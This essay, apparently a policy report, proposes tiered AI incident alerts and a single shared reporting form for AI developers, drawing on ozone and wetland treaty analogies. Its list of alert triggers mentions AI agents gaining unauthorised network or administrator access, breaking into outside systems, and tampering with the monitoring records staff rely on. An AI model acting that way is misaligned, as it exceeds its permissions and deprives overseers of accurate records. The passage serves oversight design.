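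Companies may also come to see reporting as a mistake. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut down AI cryptography research at the companies and proposed rules for future work. A pause may be justified while officials assess the danger. But if every company that reports a discovery has to stop its research, the next company to make one may wait longer before telling anyone.

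### Confidential, shared and public alerts

The two cases call for different amounts of secrecy. Hugging Face needed technical details at once, while most people needed only to know whether their own data were safe. Other governments could have prepared for the cryptographic weaknesses without learning how to exploit them. Jackson and colleagues likewise recommend "tiered disclosure" for information about AI risk. An alert system could have three levels:

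| Level | Who gets it | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | The company's national authority, any victims, and anyone who can fix the flaw | 24 hours | What happened, the systems affected and the technical details each recipient needs |
| Shared | A duty officer in every participating government | 72 hours | The type of event, its severity, who may be at risk and how to protect them |
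| Public | Everyone | 14 days, or at once if people need to protect themselves | The developer, a general description, protective steps, and what is missing and why |

The company would send the confidential alert, and its government would send the other two. The deadlines would run from the moment any employee noticed the event, not from when senior managers understood it. Otherwise a company with poor internal communication would get more time. As with industrial accidents, the first message could be a few lines long and contain mistakes, provided that updates followed. Companies could follow the EU code's schedule, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's end.

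The triggers should be things that engineers can observe without first agreeing on how dangerous they are:

- an agent gets network access or administrator rights that nobody gave it
- a model breaks into a system outside the company
- an outsider steals or alters a model
- agents tamper with the records that staff use to monitor them
- a model finds a serious weakness in widely used software or cryptography

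Minor events will be common. If ten developers each had four a month, they would send 480 confidential alerts a year, too many for every government to read. National authorities could therefore combine minor events into a monthly list and alert other governments immediately only when people outside the company might be at risk. A second authority could examine a random sample of the minor events to make it harder to hide a serious one by calling it routine.

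Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to send its national authority a confidential alert by 27 May. If the authority had judged that outsiders were at risk, other governments would have heard by 29 May and the public by 9 June. The system would have added little after 20 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role faster than the rules would have required.

In the case of the cryptographic weaknesses, the US government would have received the technical details, as it did in reality. Within three days, other governments would have received a notice to move faster to the newer standards. The notice would have had to be safe to leak, because an alert sent to more than a hundred governments will probably reach some hostile ones. It could have described the remedy and stated that the newer standards were unaffected, without naming the weak algorithms.

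Sometimes even a vague notice could help an attacker by revealing that there is something to find. In such cases, a government could delay the shared and public alerts for up to 90 days, a period that security researchers often give companies to fix a flaw. To extend the delay, it would have to persuade a small group of security-cleared experts from several countries. The United States might well refuse to let foreigners judge its secrets. If so, it should at least publish the number of delayed alerts and how long each delay has lasted.

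Each event should have one reference number, included in every later statement about it. If Anthropic's theoretical attack and the weaknesses in existing cryptography had been given separate numbers, journalists could have told the two apart on the first day. The number could also link an incident to the code of the model involved, as the nine-character codes link decisions about modified maize.

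Companies also need a reason to send alerts early. A regulator could promise not to fine a company for a near miss it reported on time, while keeping penalties for late reports and leaving victims free to sue. The duty officers should also hold unannounced drills, since the Oder plan failed at the simplest step. If a government doesn't answer a drill message sent at three in the morning, the others will know they need a different contact before a real incident happens.

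## Dividing the work among AI bodies without duplicate reporting

Environment ministries, like AI developers, have to fill in several forms about the same facts. They have done so for decades because nearly every treaty has its own secretariat and its own questions. In a small country, the same two or three officials may have to answer all of them. Governments have tried several remedies, but none has fully solved the problem. The bodies that deal with AI are newer and could still avoid much of this duplication.

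### Two sets of ozone figures

Developing countries report their refrigerants to both the ozone secretariat and the Multilateral Fund. The secretariat needs national totals, but the fund also asks how people used each chemical, for example to make foam or repair air conditioners. Each request is reasonable, and often the same official answers both.

Blends make the two sets hard to reconcile because, according to UNEP, countries report HFCs to the fund as pure gases or as blends, while their reports to the secretariat may use either form or a combination. R-410A, a common refrigerant for air conditioners, is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125 by weight. Suppose a country imports 100 tonnes of R-410A and 20 tonnes of pure HFC-32. It names the blend on the fund's form and lists the ingredients on the secretariat's:

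| | Fund's form, tonnes | Secretariat's form, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| R-410A | 100 | 0 |
| HFC-32 | 20 | 70 |
| HFC-125 | 0 | 50 |
| Total in tonnes of CO2 equivalent | 222,250 | 222,250 |

Both forms are correct and the climate totals agree, but every row is different. Staff can calculate the secretariat's figures from the fund's because R-410A has a fixed composition. They can't do the reverse, since 70 tonnes of HFC-32 and 50 of HFC-125 could also have arrived as pure gases. If a country uses both methods on one form, only someone with the import papers can work out the correct figures.

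Double reporting has had one benefit. The fund's staff found errors in a few countries' HFC figures, and the governments corrected them immediately. A second reader with a different purpose can notice mistakes the first missed, so a good remedy would let officials report their figures once and still have both bodies check them.

### Four reports on one lake

Lake Nakuru in Kenya is a protected wetland, part of a World Heritage site and a feeding ground for migratory flamingos. The government has to report on it, directly or as part of a national summary, under the conventions on wetlands, world heritage, migratory species and biodiversity. All four reports cover how well the country protects such places, but their questions are worded differently and their cycles range from about three years to about six, so an official can rarely copy an answer from one report to the next. Reports under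 the wildlife trade convention overlap less because they mainly cover trade figures, though they also cover laws and enforcement.

Few figures exist on the cost of duplicate reporting. The closest come from a 2017 European Commission review, which estimated that 181 reporting duties in EU environmental law cost about €22 million a year in total. That is about €122,000 per duty, or €4,300 per duty for each of the 28 countries that were then members, which is a small sum for a large country such as Germany. The review did not measure duplication between treaties, and its average is a poor guide to small countries, where the main burden is that officials put off other work, such as site visits, to write reports.

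Governments have written this complaint into their agreements. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl quote the 2022 biodiversity framework, which says reviews must avoid placing an "undue burden" on parties. Governments that simply dislike review can also use that wording, so it matters whether a proposal to reduce the burden removes duplicate questions or questions that governments would rather not answer.

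### Shared portals, tools and staff

The easiest remedy was to put the treaties' documents in one place. Secretariats began work on a joint website, InforMEA, in 2009 and launched it in 2011 with help from the UN Environment Programme. It brings together decisions, national reports, official contacts and meeting dates from about twenty global treaties and several regional ones. A researcher can use it to find what Kenya reported about its wetlands under each treaty, but it does little to reduce the work of Kenyan officials, who still have to write every report.

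The UN Environment Programme later built the Data Reporting Tool (DaRT) for officials who write reports under the biodiversity treaties. Each country gets a private online workspace, where officials can store a piece of information once, link it to the questions it helps answer, and reuse it in later reports. New officials can also see what their predecessors wrote. DaRT is more useful than a shared library, but it is voluntary, and officials still have to rewrite an answer when two treaties require slightly different information.

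Pacific island governments, with Australian support, tried to go further by testing a single template that combined the questions from five biodiversity treaties. It suited countries with very few staff, but it never replaced the treaties' separate forms and reporting dates.

The three chemicals treaties, the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, went furthest in sharing staff. Their subjects overlap. PCBs, a group of toxic industrial oils, fall under the Stockholm convention while they are in use and under both Basel and Stockholm once they become waste. In 2008 and 2009, the parties to each convention agreed to coordinate their work. They appointed a joint head of the three secretariats in 2011, and the staff then reorganised by task so that, for example, one legal team could serve all three treaties. Since 2013 the three conferences have met back to back, so delegates make one trip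 instead of three.

After the merger, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization still runs part of the Rotterdam secretariat from Rome, and each convention has its own members and budget and makes its own decisions. A party still submits a Basel report every year and a Stockholm report every four years, even if the same people in Geneva receive both.

None of these remedies changed the questions on the treaties' reporting forms. A secretariat can build a website or share a lawyer without much argument, but only the parties can rewrite a form, and each treaty's parties meet separately and want to keep their figures comparable over time. AI bodies have far less past data to keep comparable, so they can agree on common questions more easily now than later. The OECD issued its current form for companies in 2026, New York's rules start in January 2027, and the parties to the Council of Europe's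 treaty have not yet chosen a format.

### Who does what on AI

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) recommends asking which functions international AI governance needs, and worrying less about which existing institution it should copy. Microsoft has a commercial interest in consistent rules across borders, but the advice is sound. Sorting the main bodies by function shows where they overlap and what they leave undone:

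| Function | Who does it in late 2026 | Where two or more do the same job | What nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | OECD, through voluntary company reports; the EU's AI Office and California, through legal duties and the EU's code | Companies describe similar safeguards to all three | Collect regular figures from governments on chips, training runs and unreleased models |
| Reviewing | National AI institutes and the AI Office, mainly by testing models | Several institutes may test the same model | Routinely check whether reports are true |
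| Assessing science | UN scientific panel; International AI Safety Report | Both assess the risks of general-purpose AI about once a year | Answer governments' technical questions on request |
| Sharing incidents | OECD news monitor; EU and state regulators; Frontier Model Forum | Regulators take separate reports of one event | Warn other governments as a matter of duty |
| Building capacity | UNESCO, the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), the OECD and others | Several offer training and policy advice to the same countries | Agree who helps which country |

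The most crowded row covers work that doesn't require anyone to disclose information. Governments like to offer training and adopt principles. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) describes two sets of principles, one from the OECD with 46 adherents and one from UNESCO with 193. Neither set is binding. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* also includes capacity-building among its themes, although its mandate is to draw on existing programmes. This overlap wastes some money but does little harm.

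The empty cells are more worrying because they include nearly everything a government would need to trust a rival's account of its AI development, and another body offering courses would not fill them.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The newest body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by then, of which China was the first to approve the agreement, and was still preparing for full operations (EconoTimes, *China Gives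 First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

WAICO's work is therefore still mostly a plan. RCC, a grouping of communications agencies from former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. China also wants WAICO to build AI skills in developing countries, which would put it in the crowded last row of the table. RCC's list does not include collecting or checking reports from developers.

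Opinions differ on how much WAICO matters. At its launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, a collection of comments from European researchers, is warier. One comment says China's bid for leadership is so far more aspiration than achievement, but warns that Europe should watch which countries follow Serbia, a founding member. Another doubts most observers' assumption that WAICO is mainly a body for setting norms.

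The United States has its own groups. The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* counts 25 signatories to the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership launched in December 2025, and 35 to a separate statement on AI opportunities. When the article appeared, American officials had drafted but not sent a letter warning those 35 against "duplicative initiatives". The draft did not name China or WAICO, but it shows that a complaint about duplication can be a way of asking countries to take sides.

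If WAICO and the OECD each design a reporting form, a country in both groups would have to fill in two, and nobody could compare the answers. But WAICO also has members that the OECD lacks, most importantly China. Because WAICO has barely begun work, other governments could offer it a common form now with almost no effort.

### Five designs for the missing work

Researchers have proposed many new institutions. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models, from scientific panels to emergency response. Five designs bear directly on reporting:

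- A global AI observatory. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, propose a body that would keep a database of incidents, a registry of the most important AI systems and basic facts on spending and use. It would also study AI's effects, suggest policies and publish a yearly report.
- A framework convention. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas recommend a treaty with a wide scope that also contains specific duties from the start, on issues where states already agree. They warn that many framework conventions without such duties have been ineffective.
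- Certification of countries. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an organisation that would certify whether each country regulates civilian AI properly. Members would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.
- A wider OECD framework. The OECD would extend its company reports to more countries and add a form for governments.
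- A small secretariat for the UN panel. Permanent staff would gather figures for the panel's scientists to interpret.

These designs differ most clearly in their access to company data. The observatory would have to persuade companies to share it, as would a UN secretariat. Mulgan and colleagues expected that companies could not control the agenda for long without pooling knowledge, but three years later companies still decide most of what outsiders learn about unreleased models.

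Certification deals with this better, because national regulators already have legal power over companies. The international organisation would check the regulators, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national authorities and leaves them to inspect the airlines. Trager and colleagues argue that this arrangement would ease fears that foreign inspectors might carry secrets home. A country with few specialists could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

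No design would easily include both the United States and China. The United States has rejected the UN panel's authority and is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. China is not a member of the OECD, but it belongs to the G20, which based its AI principles on the OECD's. The two countries can sign the same text when it requires little of them. In February 2026 both joined more than 80 countries in the New Delhi Declaration, which MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, describes as non-binding. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group could begin and admit others later.

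They also think governments could agree on the proposed organisation's structure within six months of a summit and leave the standards for later. That looks optimistic, because the Council of Europe's treaty, which has no trade penalties, had only one ratification two years after it opened for signature.

| Design | Access to company data | United States and China | Speed | Overlap with existing bodies |
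|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory | Voluntary | Would have to win over both | Could start without a treaty | High, since the UN panel and OECD have taken up several of its tasks |
| Framework convention | Depends on the duties states accept | Hard to attract both | Years | Low if it uses existing bodies |
| Certification | Strong, through national regulators | Could start without one of them, but trade penalties would be weaker | Years | Low |
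| Wider OECD framework | Voluntary at first | United States inside, China outside | Months | Low, since it extends an existing form |
| UN panel secretariat | Only what others hand over | Experts from both, but the US government opposed | Months | Moderate |

It seems best to start by having companies deal only with national regulators, as in the certification proposal, and having the regulators use a common form based on the OECD's. The observatory's registry would collect the answers. A convention could make the system binding later, once governments knew which questions produced useful answers.

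### One filing from start to finish

Suppose an American developer finishes training a model in February 2027. Under a single-filing system, five things would happen:

1. The company files a report with its national authority. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be a natural choice, although Congress would have to give it the power to demand reports.
2. The authority looks for gaps, gives the model a code and keeps the full report.
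3. Within five working days, the authority's software sends the agreed fields to a shared register. Anyone can read some of them, and participating governments can read the rest.
4. Each body takes what it needs. The OECD publishes the public answers as the company's yearly report, and the UN panel uses totals and medians. The EU's AI Office, as the regulator in a market where the company sells the model, receives the fuller report that EU rules require.
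5. If the company finds a mistake, it corrects the figure once. The register keeps the old figure and the date of the change, so nobody can quietly rewrite history.

The fields need to be as detailed as the most demanding user requires. Suppose the main training run took 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and later training took another 10^25. California counts both, so the model is over the state's threshold of 10^26, but a regulator that counted only the main run would place it below. The two offices would need separate reports if the company entered only the total, whereas each could apply its own rule if the company entered the two numbers separately. Similarly, most of the ozone officials' trouble with blends would disappear if every country recorded the blend by name and software calculated the ingredients.

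The participating bodies also have to keep the form from growing. A committee with one seat for each body could revise it once a year. A body that wanted a new question would have to show that no existing field answered it and that the body would use the answer. Urgent questions could go into an optional section for six months while the committee decided whether to add them, because the form would otherwise soon fall behind the technology.

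The same committee could divide the other jobs. The network of AI institutes is best placed to set testing methods and nominate reviewers. Each developing country could choose UNESCO, the ITU, the OECD or WAICO to lead its training and advice, and the register could list these choices. Countries would then avoid taking the same course from four different bodies, and no body could claim a region as its own.

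### Counting the filings

The table below counts what one large American developer would send to public bodies in a year. It assumes one new model that qualifies for the strictest rules in each place, and one serious incident that takes about a month to resolve. It also assumes the company has signed the EU's code and takes part in the voluntary OECD and US government schemes, and that New York will require a quarterly summary like California's. The count leaves out documents the company publishes but doesn't send to a public body, and anything it files in Illinois or outside the US and EU.

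| Filing | Rules in 2026 | Rules from January 2027 | Single filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly risk summaries | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Notice of a model above the EU threshold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EU model report and six-month update | 2 | 2 | 1, with the update in a quarterly filing |
| Yearly assessment of the safety framework | 1 | 1 | 0, attached to a quarterly filing |
| OECD report | 1 | 1 | 0, drawn from the register |
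| Submission for US government testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Incident: first reports, EU update and final report | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 19 | 10 |

The number of filings would fall by almost half compared with 2027, but the amount of work would fall by less. If the EU model report and its update take 600 hours together and each of the other 17 filings takes 40, the company would spend 1,280 hours a year. (The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that one toxic release form takes about 36 hours.) With a single filing, the company would still have to write the model report, the update and the framework assessment, so its total would fall to about 1,000 hours, a saving of 22%.

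Saving 280 hours would be trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but would mean more to a small developer or a regulator with four staff. The larger benefit is that everyone would work from the same figures. If the OECD, the EU and the UN panel disagreed about a model, they would know that the disagreement came from their judgement rather than from differences between reporting forms.

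The saving also depends on California and New York changing their laws to accept a copy of the national filing as meeting their own rules. New York's law so far allows this only for incident reports. State lawmakers may reasonably refuse to go further until a federal authority has shown that it passes reports on promptly and in full.

### Secrecy

Companies will object, with reason, that a single full report would be a perfect target for spies. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen the background-check records of about 21.5 million people from one agency. A national office that held every developer's training details would attract attackers at least as capable.

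However, a company could keep its test logs and training records in its own building and file only a digital fingerprint of each document with the office. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the document's contents, and even a small edit changes it. Anyone who stole the fingerprints would learn almost nothing about the model. Reviewers who later visited the company could recalculate the codes to check that nobody had altered the records since filing.

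The shared register would hold even less, mainly dates, broad bands and summaries of test results. Some of that would still be sensitive, especially for a country with a single developer, because other governments would learn roughly when that developer's next product might appear. Governments that want the same information about their rivals will have to accept some of this exposure. They could reduce it by waiting until the following quarter to share the exact date a model came into internal use.

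### Rivalry

A harder objection is that the United States and China will never trust the same register. The United States may regard a UN host as hostile, and China would probably see the OECD the same way. If WAICO hosted the register, the distrust would come from the United States instead.

Weather forecasters faced a similar difficulty during the Cold War. In 1963 the World Meteorological Organization set up a system for sharing observations, with world centres in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne. Each centre could work with the same data, and no single power controlled the exchange. Governments could use the same arrangement for AI. The OECD and WAICO could each run a copy of the register, using the same form and model codes, and exchange the agreed fields every day. Each government could then file only with the body it prefers.

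Weather data are much less sensitive than AI data, and both superpowers needed them to make their own forecasts. An American official gains nothing comparable from telling China about an unreleased model. The exchange would therefore have to be reciprocal for each field in the report. If China withheld its number of unreleased models, the United States could leave its own number out of China's copy while still reporting its chips.

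If only the United States or China took part, American participation would matter more, because the United States has far more computing power. It also belongs to the OECD, and several of its companies already file reports there. A register that began with the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea would cover most frontier development. But it would not give those governments the reassurance about China that American officials want most. Keeping the form open to WAICO from the start would at least avoid having to merge two incompatible systems later.

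### Weak national authorities

A single filing also gives every international body the same bad figure if the national office is short of staff, afraid of a powerful company or under orders to hide something. Under the present system, the EU might still catch a company that misled California.

This is the strongest argument for some duplication, and the ozone fund's discovery of errors supports it. But several reports from the same company provide less protection than they seem to, because the same team usually writes them from the same spreadsheet. Outside tests, customs records and disclosures by staff are better checks because the company does not write them. A single-filing system should keep those channels separate.

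The system can also expose an office's failures. The fields should pass to the register automatically after five working days unless an official blocks them, and any blocked field should be marked with the official's reason. The company should receive a receipt showing what the register holds, so that it can tell the reviewers if the office has changed or withheld a figure. A company that conspired with its government would stay silent, and then only the outside checks would help.

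Reviewers should examine the offices as well as the reports, as Trager and colleagues propose for whole countries. They could check whether an office has enough engineers, can demand documents and has ever rejected a company's report. An office that failed would lose the right to file for its companies, which would again have to report separately to each regulator. This would give companies a reason to lobby for a competent office at home.
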